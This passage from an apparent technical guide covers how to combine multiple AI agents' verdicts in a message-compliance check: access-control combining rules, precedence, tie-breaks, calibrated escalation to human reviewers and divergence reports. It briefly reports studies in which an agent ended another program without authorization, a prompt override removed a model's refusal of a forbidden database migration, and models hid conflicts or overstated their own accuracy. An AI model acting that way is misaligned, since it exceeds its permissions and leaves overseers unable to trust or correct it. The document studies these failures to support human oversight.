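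People can also provide a different kind of check. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human annotators, if they are interchangeable, would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. But a system that asks a person only when agents disagree would never show that person the 20 violations in the blind spot, because all five agents clear them.

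## Precedence rules and tie-breaking

Vote thresholds give every agent equal weight, even if only one has searched the register of agreements. A precedence rule ranks verdicts or agents in advance, so a higher-ranked one can prevail regardless of the vote count. If neither the votes nor the ranking produces a winner, the aggregator needs a tie-break.

### Combining rules from access control

Software that controls access to files and services has long had explicit precedence rules, because one company policy may permit a request that another forbids. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a language for writing these policies and several algorithms for combining their results. Each policy returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if it does not concern the request, or "Indeterminate" if an error, such as missing information, prevents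 an answer. In the message check, "Permit" corresponds to clearing the message, "Deny" to flagging it, and "Indeterminate" to a failed check.

Four of the algorithms work as follows:

- Deny-overrides: a single "Deny" decides the case. Without one, the case stays undecided if a failed check could have returned "Deny".
- Permit-overrides: a single "Permit" decides the case. Without one, the case stays undecided if a failed check could have returned "Permit".
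- First-applicable: the program goes through the policies in their listed order and takes the first "Permit" or "Deny". If it meets an error before that, it stops without a decision.
- Only-one-applicable: if exactly one policy applies, its result counts. If several apply, the case stays undecided, even if they agree.

Two simpler algorithms always reach a decision. Deny-unless-permit permits the request if any policy permits it and otherwise denies it. Permit-unless-deny denies the request if any policy denies it and otherwise permits it.

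The table applies all six rules to three agents, each of which checks the message against its own policy. Verdicts appear in the order the agents are listed, and a failed agent could have returned either verdict.

| Algorithm | Clear, failed, flag | Clear, failed, clear | All three failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Stop | Undecided | Undecided |
| Permit-overrides | Release | Release | Undecided |
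| First-applicable | Release | Release | Undecided |
| Only-one-applicable | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Deny-unless-permit | Release | Release | Stop |
| Permit-unless-deny | Stop | Release | Release |

The same three verdicts can stop the message, release it or leave it undecided, depending on the combining rule. Under first-applicable, the outcome also depends on the order of the list, so the message stops if the flag comes first. First-applicable suits a company that lists exceptions before a general rule, but the order of parallel agents usually has no meaning. Only-one-applicable is useless for agents that vote on the same question. It could help when each agent covers a separate area, because it detects when two policies apply to the same message.

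A combining rule can easily overlook failed checks. Despite its cautious name, deny-unless-permit releases a message as soon as one agent clears it. Permit-unless-deny gives priority to flags but releases a message even if every agent failed. Deny-overrides is the safest of the six for the message check. It works like the any-flag rule, with the same false alarms, but it does not treat a failed check as a clear. Its result also depends on what the failed check could have returned, so if a component that could only have granted an exception fails, the message still goes out when another agent clears it.

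In XACML, a separate program called the enforcement point carries out the decision, and its type determines what happens in undecided cases. A deny-biased enforcement point releases a message only on "Permit", while a permit-biased one stops it only on "Deny". OASIS doesn't define what the basic type does in undecided cases, so developers have to choose. A deny-biased enforcement point can still resubmit the request or consult another decision-maker.

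None of these algorithms reports the results that lost. A policy can attach an obligation to its decision, such as notifying a compliance officer, and the enforcement point may release the message only if it can fulfil that obligation. But deny-overrides can stop at the first "Deny" and may process the policies in any order, so the obligations attached to the decision can vary between runs. To preserve dissent, an aggregator therefore has to collect every verdict before it applies the rule.

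Newer systems for controlling AI agents use the same ideas. *Tether* (2026) denies an agent's action if any matching rule denies it, and each policy sets a default for actions that no rule matches.

### Ranking by role, evidence or severity

The simplest ranking gives some agents more authority than others. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which eight agents assess network access requests. Three core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and a denial from any of them ends the evaluation. If all three allow the request, the system consults supporting agents, such as those that check compliance and activity logs. It then combines the agents' scores, weighted by confidence, and compares the result with a threshold. A supporting agent cannot block a request on its own.

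Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent could block legitimate requests but could never admit an unauthorized one alone. This holds only if the remaining agents catch what the compromised one lets through. The system was 95.0 percent accurate in their tests, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the ranking. Skipping the supporting agents after a denial saves work, but then nobody learns whether they would have disagreed.

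An agent's role shows what it should know, but not what it checked. Some of the medical systems, for example, deferred to an agent labelled "Radiology" without looking at the scan again. Ranking verdicts by their evidence avoids this problem. In the message check, a result from the register of agreements would outrank the account manager's mention of "our agreement", whichever agent reported it.

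*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which evidence overrides a prohibition. An organization forbids all exports of regulated data, but a written priority rule lets an agent export the data if it presents a credential from the compliance department. The policy specifies whose signature counts, so a credential from anyone else has no effect. A "deny always wins" rule would be too rigid here because it would block every legitimate exception. A company could also let signed agreements override prohibitions in this way.

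A ranking by severity puts the most serious verdict first. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ranks "Deny" first, then "Approve", which means that approval is required, and then "Allow". If several statements have the same effect, the most specific one takes precedence. The middle rank suggests a similar place for "conflicting evidence", a verdict that majority votes often erased in Xu's experiments. It could rank above "clear" but below "violation", and it would hold the message. The drawback could be considerable, because letting one "conflicting" vote decide made Xu's panel less accurate on one-sided claims. This ranking therefore makes sense mainly if a short delay does little harm.

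Systems can combine these approaches. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a system for smart homes, the agent responsible for fire, gas and smoke wins every conflict it is involved in. A language model arbitrates other conflicts using the full context, and a fixed order of priority is the last fallback. The system logs the conflicting commands and why one of them won.

Designers should write down whichever ranking they choose before the system runs. *SARC* (2026) makes the conflict rule part of the system's specification. It allows an action only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it, and it escalates cases that need an undeclared way of combining authority. A written rule may still miss some conflicts. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reviews existing methods and finds that none gives formal guarantees when a soft policy, such as one on content, conflicts with a hard access rule.

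### Overrides that can only make the outcome stricter

A developer can allow a later check to make a decision more cautious but not less cautious. *DSA* (Zhu and Shi, 2026) describes a stock research system that uses this rule. A decision agent weighs the other agents' opinions and a summary of their disagreements, then recommends buying, holding or selling. A component named RiskGuard can then downgrade "buy" to "hold" or "sell", and "hold" to "sell", but it can never upgrade a recommendation.

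In the message check, the outcomes could run from "release" through "hold" to "block". If *d* is the original decision and each of several overrides sets a minimum *m* on this scale, the final outcome is the strictest of them:

final outcome = max(*d*, *m*₁, *m*₂, …)

This outcome is the same whichever check finishes first. That matters in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where developers can attach checks called hooks to certain events, such as the moment before the agent uses a tool. According to Anthropic, a hook can deny a tool call even in a mode that bypasses permission checks, but a hook that returns "allow" cannot override a deny rule in the settings. Hooks can also rewrite a tool's input, and two rewritten inputs have no natural order of strictness. If several hooks rewrite the same input, the last one to finish prevails. Because hooks run in parallel, which one finishes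 last can vary, so Anthropic advises against having more than one hook modify the same tool's input.

An override that can only make a verdict stricter can add false alarms but cannot correct one from an earlier step. A company therefore needs a separate way to release wrongly held messages, such as a signed credential or a decision by a compliance officer.

The approach also needs an agreed scale of strictness. Zhu and Shi treat "sell" as the least aggressive recommendation, but selling a share can lose money too. Their program passed all 1,457 of their software tests, which shows that it follows its specification, including RiskGuard's permitted changes, but not that the override improves recommendations.

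### Why code should apply the rule

A developer could write the ranking into a prompt and let a language model apply it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested what models do when two legitimate sources contradict each other. One source was a memory of the user's preferences, and the other was a "skill", a file with the developer's instructions for a task. Three open-weight models worked through 52 scenarios covering conflicts about facts, output format, procedures and permissions. Code checked which source the model followed in each of 1,383 runs.

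The models differed most on permissions, where the skill required an action that the user's memory forbade, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill in 97 percent of these runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 77 percent and GPT-OSS-20B in 28 percent. Changing the model could therefore reverse the outcome under the same policy.

The order of the text also mattered. When Pandey moved the skill closer to the task, all three models followed it more often on factual and procedural conflicts, by 6 to 28 percentage points. On format conflicts, the two Llama models followed it less often.

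Pandey then added an instruction that the skill must take "absolute and total precedence", which raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance on permission conflicts from 28 to 90 percent. This also removed a safeguard, because the model had previously declined most of the forbidden actions. Despite the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B still followed the memory in 59 percent of factual conflicts and 64 percent of procedural ones. A precedence rule in a prompt makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it, and a general rule can have effects that its writer did not intend.

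The models also failed to mention the conflict in 89 percent of runs, and when they acted through a tool, they almost never wrote any accompanying text. The 89 percent figure may be slightly too high, because a simple word-based rule classified the responses and could miss unusual phrasing. The scenarios also came from one person, and the models were small or old by current standards.

Stronger models have had trouble with longer rankings. Pandey cites a benchmark with up to twelve levels of authority. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5 percent, although it had scored over 99 percent on tests with two levels. Newer models may do better, but a few lines of code can apply a twelve-level ranking without error once the verdicts and ranks are in a fixed format.

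An agent that notices a conflict may still act on its own instead of leaving the decision to others. *ClashBench* (2026) gave agents tasks that required a resource another program was already using. In 77.7 percent of the runs with deliberate interference, the agent had explicitly recognized the conflict. The software surrounding the agent also affected the outcome. In one case, Claude Code refused to end the other program without authorization, while OpenCode, another coding tool, ended it.

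The precedence rule belongs in code, where an auditor can read and rerun it. *SARC* rejects natural-language negotiation between agents for this reason. Models can still gather evidence and explain each verdict.

### What each tie-break favors

Ties can occur when the number of agents is even, or when agents can choose among more than two verdicts. The usual tie-breaks differ in whom they favor and in whether they give the same result when rerun on the same verdicts.

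| Tie-break | What it favors | Same result from the same verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | The cautious outcome | Yes |
| Lowest index | The agent that the developer listed first | Yes |
| Random draw | Neither side | Only with the same seed and order of draws |
| Seeded hash | Neither side | Yes, with the same seed |
| Confidence weighting | Agents that report high confidence | Yes, if the system stores the scores |
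| "Undefined" | Neither side | Yes |
| Extra reviewer | The side the reviewer tends to take | Depends on the reviewer |

XACML's deny-biased enforcement is a safe default. The choice of default can matter more than it seems because it decides every tie. If only four of the five agents from the earlier example checked its 10,000 messages and erred independently, they would split two against two on about 26 violations and 134 clean messages.

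| Rule for a two–two split | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the message | 0.916 | 139 |
| Release the message | 0.652 | 5 |
| Random draw, or follow agent 1 | 0.784 | 72 |

Stopping tied messages is better than letting them through if a missed violation does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Breaking four agents' ties at random gives exactly the same recall and false-alarm rate as a majority vote of three such agents, so the fourth agent adds nothing. A company that uses an even number of agents should choose a default deliberately or remove one agent.

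Following agent 1 is an example of the lowest-index rule. If all agents are equally good, the rule performs like a random draw on average, but it always gives the same agent the casting vote. It can also make a team slower. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) describes simulated robots on a grid that sometimes chose the same goal. In one example, robot 1 needed three steps to reach the contested goal and five to reach another, while robot 2 needed four and eight. The rule gave the contested goal to robot 1, so the team needed eight steps. It would have needed only five if robot 2 had been given that goal.

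Sinishaw and colleagues tested an alternative in which each robot's copy of a model named the robot that should get the goal. If the copies disagreed, they tried once more with the candidates in reverse order, and a seeded random draw settled any remaining disagreement. The seven models needed the draw in 0 to 16.3 percent of conflicts. With every model, the robots finished sooner than under the lowest-index rule, by an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps. That gain came mostly from considering the costs rather than from the draw. Compliance agents could similarly re-examine a tied message before any arbitrary rule applies.

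A seeded draw is repeatable only if the program makes all its draws in the same order, which is hard to ensure when agents run in parallel. A seeded hash avoids this problem because the result for one message does not depend on any other. The code computes a fixed-length number from a secret seed and the message's identifier, and stops the message if the number is odd. But any tie-break that releases half of the tied messages is easy to exploit in a compliance check. If every version of a message ties, a sender who alters and resends it has a 75 percent chance of getting it out within two attempts.

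Confidence weighting, as in Roy and colleagues' trust score, rarely produces an exact tie. But Xu's judges were almost as confident when they wrongly picked a side as when they were right, so confidence scores may add little information.

Labelling a tie "Undefined" leaves it unresolved. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses this label for panels of three small models that judge whether an answer is correct. A panel can split three ways because a judge's own verdict is "Undefined" if the program cannot read its response. The label records the tie accurately, but the next program needs a rule for handling it. If that program stops only messages labelled "violation", it will release those labelled "Undefined".

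Agents' votes can change between runs, so a decision may not be repeatable even if the tie-break rule is. Shu tested 15 pairings of a judge with a closely contested program, with the judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize random variation. Each pairing was rerun five times, and in three of them the verdict changed at least once. An auditor can therefore reproduce a decision only if the system stored the original verdicts.

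### Extra reviewers and close votes

A close vote can go to an extra reviewer that brings new evidence. Shu mentions a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that calls a logic-checking program when five models split three to two. In Shu's experiment with seven judges, replacing one vote in each four–three split with the result of a software test improved the panel's accuracy. However, the test alone and the best single judge (87.16 percent) were both more accurate than the improved panel.

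The gain depended on whose vote the test replaced. When the test disagrees with a four–three majority, it reverses the result only if it replaces one of the four winning votes. A randomly chosen vote is one of those four with probability 4/7, so random replacement raised accuracy by 1.82 points, four sevenths of the 3.18 points gained by always replacing a winning vote. A developer who adds a reviewer should therefore specify whether it can overturn the result or only adds another opinion.

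The test in this experiment suited the panel unusually well. It was part of the full set of tests that defined correctness, so it never rejected a correct program. The judges rejected correct programs 33.7 percent of the time in close votes and 7.5 percent of the time in other votes. A reviewer that both rejects correct programs and accepts incorrect ones might help less.

In a panel with an even number of judges, the outcome assigned to a tie determines which close votes an extra reviewer can change. Shu examined panels of six in which a tie counted as "incorrect". A program needs at least four "correct" votes to pass, so changing one vote alters the result only if there are three or four. If there are two, one more produces a tie, and the program still fails. Replacing a random judge's vote with the test result raised accuracy by 30.1 points on ties, by 0.8 points on four–two votes for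 "correct", and not at all on four–two votes for "incorrect".

The same holds for four compliance agents if a tie stops the message. Changing one vote can alter the outcome when one or two agents flag the message, but not when three do, because two flags would still stop it. If a tie releases the message, changing one vote can alter the outcome only when two or three agents flag it. A reviewer who replaces a single vote should therefore look at messages where one vote can alter the outcome under the system's tie rule.

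## When to hand a disagreement to a person

A person can often settle a case that the agents cannot, for example by asking the account manager for the signed agreement. But reviews take time, and five agents with the error rates used so far disagree about almost a quarter of all messages. Nearly all of those messages are clean, so a company needs a rule for choosing which disagreements a person should review.

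### Comparing a review with the best automatic decision

Suppose a missed violation costs the company 1,000, blocking a clean message costs 50, and a review costs 5 and always gives the right answer. If a message has probability *p* of breaking the policy, the expected costs are:

- Release: 1,000 × *p*
- Block: 50 × (1 − *p*)
- Review: 5

A review is worthwhile if it costs less than either automatic decision. It costs less than releasing the message if *p* is above 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, and less than blocking it if 1 − *p* is above 5/50, which means *p* must be below 90 percent. The company should escalate messages with a *p* between 0.5 and 90 percent, release those below that range and block those above it. Without a reviewer, it should block any message with a *p* above 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent.

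In the five-agent example, *p* for a given number of flags is the share of messages with that many flags that are violations. The table assumes that the agents err independently.

| Flags | Messages per 10,000 | Chance of a violation | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,661 | 0.003% | Release |
| 1 | 2,019 | 0.14% | Release |
| 2 | 225 | 5.9% | Review |
| 3 | 42 | 73% | Review |
| 4 | 36 | 99% | Block |
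| 5 | 17 | Almost 100% | Block |

The company would review about 267 messages. Its total expected cost would be about 4,430, mostly from the three violations it would still release. The best rule without a reviewer blocks every message with at least two flags and costs about 14,260, mainly because it blocks 224 clean messages. Reviewing every disagreement would cost about 11,860, since reviewing the messages with only one flag would cost about 10,100 and prevent only about 2,800 in harm.

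In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for an agent that can make one kind of error. If a review costs *c* and an error costs *e*, the agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*e*. This gives thresholds of 99.5 percent for releasing a message and 90 percent for blocking one. They also prove that systematically over- or underestimating this chance raises the expected cost, and that the cost grows with the bias.

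### When the number of flags misleads

A lone flag means much more if only one agent could see the relevant record. Suppose only one agent can search the register of agreements, and the other four would be equally likely to clear the message whether or not an agreement exists. Their clears then carry no information. The chance of a violation depends on the one flag alone:

0.01 × 0.70 / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 12.4 percent

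That is almost 90 times the figure in the table and well within the range for a review. The code can distinguish the two situations only if its input includes what each agent examined.

Shared errors also change these figures. If no agent can detect 20 of the 100 violations, as in the blind spot described earlier, the chance that a message with two flags is a violation falls from 5.9 to 0.56 percent, which barely justifies a review. A message that all five agents clear then has a 0.26 percent chance of being a violation, so reviewing all such messages would be worthwhile only if a missed violation cost more than about 1,900. A company with enough labelled cases should count how many messages with two flags were violations instead of relying on the formula.

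Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer misses one violation in ten, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 100 × *p*. The lower limit for escalation barely changes, but the upper limit drops from 90 to 30 percent. The company should block messages with three flags automatically, because a reviewer would wrongly release some of them, which would do more harm than blocking them all.

### Leaving the choice to the model

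A developer could ask the agent itself whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and toxic comments. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar ones. The model then made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The models differed greatly in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91 percent. For two models, the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate half the time was above 100 percent, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Replacing one model with another from the same company could therefore substantially change how many cases people have to review.

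The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. They were too high in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average (80 percent, compared with an actual 78 percent), but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The researchers told the models that an error was four times as bad as a review, which meant they should escalate when accuracy was below 75 percent. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0 percent of the time without this information and 63.9 percent with it. When it had the information and could also reason at length, it reached 78.8 percent. The information and longer reasoning together raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

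Training Qwen to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its score to 100 percent. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the trained model made up figures, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Code can do this calculation without training, but it needs a reliable probability as input, which is harder to obtain.

### Calibrating a single judge's confidence

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a more reliable way to estimate a model's confidence when it chooses the better of two texts. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by 21.5 percentage points on average. Simulating several human judges reduced this gap to 9.5 points. For each simulated judge, the researchers showed the model five example judgments by one person. They then averaged the probabilities from five such judges,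 so confidence was low when the judges disagreed.

They then used cases with human labels to decide how much confidence was enough:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
2. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement that allows for the small number of cases.
3. Lower the threshold in steps, and stop before this limit exceeds the rate that the user will tolerate.

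Cases below the confidence threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the case stays undecided, and a company could send it to a person.

With a target of 90 percent agreement on text summaries, a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided 55.7 percent of cases. It met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, about the rate the method guarantees. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90 percent decided 89.6 percent of cases but met the target in only 42.0 percent of splits. The undecided cases tended to be harder for people. In a test on chat answers, an average of 81.5 percent of annotators chose the majority label on undecided cases, compared with 90.2 percent on decided ones.

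More labelled cases can reduce both escalations and errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), using 384 labels instead of 96 to set the thresholds cut the median share of escalated cases from 32 to 13 percent and the risk of error from 5.2 to 2.9 percent. But no confidence threshold can catch errors a judge makes with high confidence, so a developer should count those separately.

### Answer sets for a panel of agents

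A rule that escalates only remaining disagreements would miss the cases where discussion has led all the agents to the same wrong answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tried to catch them with a method called Conformal Social Choice:

1. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each possible answer.
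2. The code averages the models' probabilities for each answer.
3. For questions with known answers, the code subtracts the pooled probability of the correct answer from 1. It then finds a value *q* that is at least as large as about 95 percent of these results.
4. For a new question, the code keeps every answer with a pooled probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

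The cut-off depends on how the models performed on the known questions. In the last round, *q* was 0.740 for mathematics, so an answer needed a pooled probability of 26 percent to stay in the set. In engineering, *q* was 0.995, so an answer needed only 0.5 percent. The system could therefore act on an engineering question only if the models had almost ruled out every other answer.

The researchers tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight subjects. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and in 23.9 percent of these they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions where the models had agreed from the start, 586 ended in a wrong consensus. The method left more than one answer for 81.9 percent of those 586 questions, so it would have sent them to a person.

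It would also have escalated 31.9 percent of the 3,434 questions on which the models correctly agreed, so people would have reviewed about 1,095 correct answers to catch about 480 wrong ones.

Simpler rules did about as well. One escalated whenever the leading answer's pooled probability was below 95 percent. It caught 79.4 percent of the wrong consensus cases but also escalated 26.8 percent of the correct ones. Two rules with thresholds tuned on the known questions caught 79.7 and 80.0 percent of the wrong cases.

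Another rule, which needs no probabilities, is to escalate every question on which the models initially disagreed. According to the published counts, this would have caught 469 of the 586 wrong consensus cases (80 percent). It would also have needlessly escalated at least 39 percent of the correct consensus cases, somewhat more than the other rules. A developer without labelled cases can reasonably start by saving the agents' first verdicts.

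Results varied widely by subject. In law, the system could settle only 6.2 percent of questions and sent the rest to a person. In mathematics, it settled almost all questions but caught only 4 of the 35 cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

The advantage of Conformal Social Choice over the simpler rules is a mathematical guarantee. If new questions resemble the known ones, the answer set contains the correct answer at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over all questions, in any round chosen beforehand. Fewer than 95 percent of the automatic decisions may still be right, and the guarantee does not hold if the system stops at the first round that leaves one answer.

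An average guarantee helps little in the message check. Only 1 percent of messages break the policy, so a system that labels every message "clear" would be right 99 percent of the time and miss every violation. The agreement target in *Trust or Escalate* has the same weakness. A company would have to calibrate separately on violations, and it would need enough known violations to do so. A shortlist is also less helpful when there are only two possible verdicts, because a list containing both gives the reviewer no new information.

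Some measures of agreement are almost useless for detecting errors. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), a model scored how closely three agents agreed after each round, and a statistical test used the scores to decide when to stop. On school maths problems, the debates lasted 1.01 rounds on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the scores were almost the same whether the agents agreed on a correct or an incorrect answer, and 99.5 percent of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. The system marks answers from debates that reach the limit as "best effort". Sending all of them to a person would be wasteful, since 94.2 percent of the MMLU answers were right.

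### Which disagreements need a person

A missing document or an unclear policy often needs a different remedy from a review.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) have a content moderation model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead to new guidelines or retraining. A small statistical model combines these labels with the language model's word probabilities and stated confidence to estimate whether the verdict is right. This gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than any single measure of uncertainty.

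In their setting, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as a missed error, so by the cost rule it would be worthwhile only if the verdict had more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. Their formula leads to more reviews because it counts the same harm twice, adding the cost of each missed error and subtracting that cost for each error caught. This lowers the limit to 32 percent.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes routing cases by comparing the agents' reasoning as well as their verdicts. If agents reason alike but reach different verdicts, they probably understand the case the same way but weigh values differently, so a person should decide. If their reasoning also differs, they may not have understood the case, so the first step is to gather more information. A company can override these defaults, for example by always escalating cases with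 high legal risk.

To test the idea, the researchers gave one model five prompts, each with a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The five agents judged 600 social media posts that human annotators had also judged. A program measured how similar the agents' explanations were. The table shows how much the annotators disagreed about the posts in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

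| Agents' reasoning | Agents' verdicts | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Decide automatically and keep the explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Disagree | Seek more information | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Disagree | Escalate to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

The results support escalating disagreements about verdicts but give little support for the finer distinctions. People disagreed almost as much about posts in the third group as about those in the fourth, although only the fourth goes straight to a person.

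The second group is more worrying. The rules treat these posts as the easiest cases and decide them automatically, yet people disagreed about them nearly as much as they did in the groups where the agents disagreed. With only 24 posts, this could be partly due to chance. It also fits the earlier finding that agents built on the same model can make the same mistake.

Wawer and Chudziak also tested how well their categories identify posts with high human disagreement. Of the posts the categories flagged, 40.1 percent had high disagreement, compared with 33.3 percent for a random choice. The categories found 84.5 percent of all such posts, but these figures imply that they flagged about 420 of the 600 posts, and a random selection of that size would find about 70 percent. The test doesn't measure the escalation rule itself, because that rule sends only 76 posts to a person, too few to include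 84.5 percent of the roughly 200 posts with high disagreement.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and the compliance team can review only 150 of the 267 that qualify. The team should start with the cases where a review saves the most compared with the better automatic decision:

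| Case | Chance of a violation | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|
| Two flags | 5.9% | 42 |
| One flag, from the only agent that could see the record | 12.4% | 39 |
| Three flags | 73% | 8 |

The team should spend its 150 reviews on messages with two flags. Messages with three flags are the most likely to break the policy, but blocking them all is already a good decision, so reviewing them adds little. The system should block the 75 or so two-flag messages left unreviewed, since at these costs blocking them is slightly cheaper than releasing them.

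*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same argument for checking language models' answers. It ranks cases by how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it could do, and what the review costs. In a test where reviewers could check 20 percent of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

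A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the review queue, where each added message delays the ones behind it. If that delay costs 10, a review effectively costs 15, and the range for escalation narrows from 0.5–90 percent to 1.5–70 percent, so messages with three flags no longer qualify for review. When the queue is short, the company can widen the range again.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a rule of this kind for social media, where reviewers are extremely scarce. In 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. For every new post, the algorithm estimates the loss expected over the time the post remains relevant if the decision is left to the AI. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already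 waiting. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

Lykouris and Weng compared this rule with an ideal use of the same reviewers' time. If the AI decides everything, or if every post goes to a reviewer, the loss beyond that ideal can grow in proportion to the time posts remain relevant. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time. The analysis assumes that reviewers always recognize harm correctly.

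The choice of cases also affects what the system can learn, because the AI gets no corrections for types of post it never sends to reviewers. A second version of the algorithm therefore sends some posts mainly because the reviewers' labels would improve later decisions. It keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time and gives it priority.

### When nobody answers

An escalated message needs a default in case no reviewer responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lets each organization choose whether an action that needs approval ends after a time limit or stays on hold. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, treats a timeout as a rejection. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from a company that makes software for long-running programs, can wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using computing power, and cancels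 the action if a person rejects it or the time runs out.

When a review times out, blocking is the better default for most messages. The cost rule would suggest the cheaper automatic decision, which in the example means blocking messages above 4.8 percent and releasing those between 0.5 and 4.8 percent. But releasing messages after a timeout gives senders an easy way around the review, such as sending them late on a Friday. A company can still release a blocked message on Monday, but it cannot reliably recall one that has left.

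For urgent messages, such as a warning to customers about a security breach, the system should contact a second reviewer well before the deadline. It should also record timeouts separately from rejections, so that anyone who later uses the records to measure the agents' accuracy doesn't count an unanswered request as a confirmed violation.

An approval can also arrive too late. In *Right to History*, an approved action repeats the permission checks, because permissions may have changed during the wait. In the message check, the code should likewise confirm that the agreement hasn't expired and that nobody has changed the attachment since the review.

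### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The law specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

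Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no threshold for escalating disagreements. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

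These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

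A check on outgoing messages is probably not a high-risk system in itself. That could change if the company used the flags to evaluate employees, because Annex III includes systems that monitor people's behaviour at work. The account manager's record might then depend on whether the compliance officer had the time and authority to overrule the agents.

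## How to show the disagreement to the person who decides

Suppose the message to the consultancy has reached a compliance officer. Four of the five agents cleared it, and the fifth, the only one that searched the register of agreements, flagged it. The officer has a few minutes and sees only what the aggregator passes on. If a language model has merged the reports, that might be this:

> The message shares customer contact details with a consultancy under an existing agreement. The review noted minor documentation points. Overall, the message appears consistent with the personal data policy.

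The summary reads well but hides the dispute. Its first sentence states that the agreement exists, although the agents disagree about that. Its second sentence describes a failed register search as a paperwork issue. An officer who trusts the summary will release the message.

### The parts of a divergence report

A divergence report states that the agents did not agree, who held what, and on what evidence. For the same message, it could look like this:

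| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome and rule | Held until a reviewer decides. The majority verdict is "clear", but a flag from the only agent that searched the register always goes to a reviewer. |
| Votes | 1 violation, 4 clear, 0 missing |
| Dissent | Agent 1: "The attachment lists customers' mobile numbers. The register contains no signed agreement with this recipient." |
| Evidence for a violation | Attachment, column "Mobile"; register search for the consultancy's name, no result |
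| Evidence against | Message text: "our agreement" |
| Not checked | Agents 2 to 5 did not search the register. No agent read the earlier correspondence or searched for the consultancy's parent company. |
| What would settle it | A signed agreement that covers this data and is still valid. The account manager may have a copy. |

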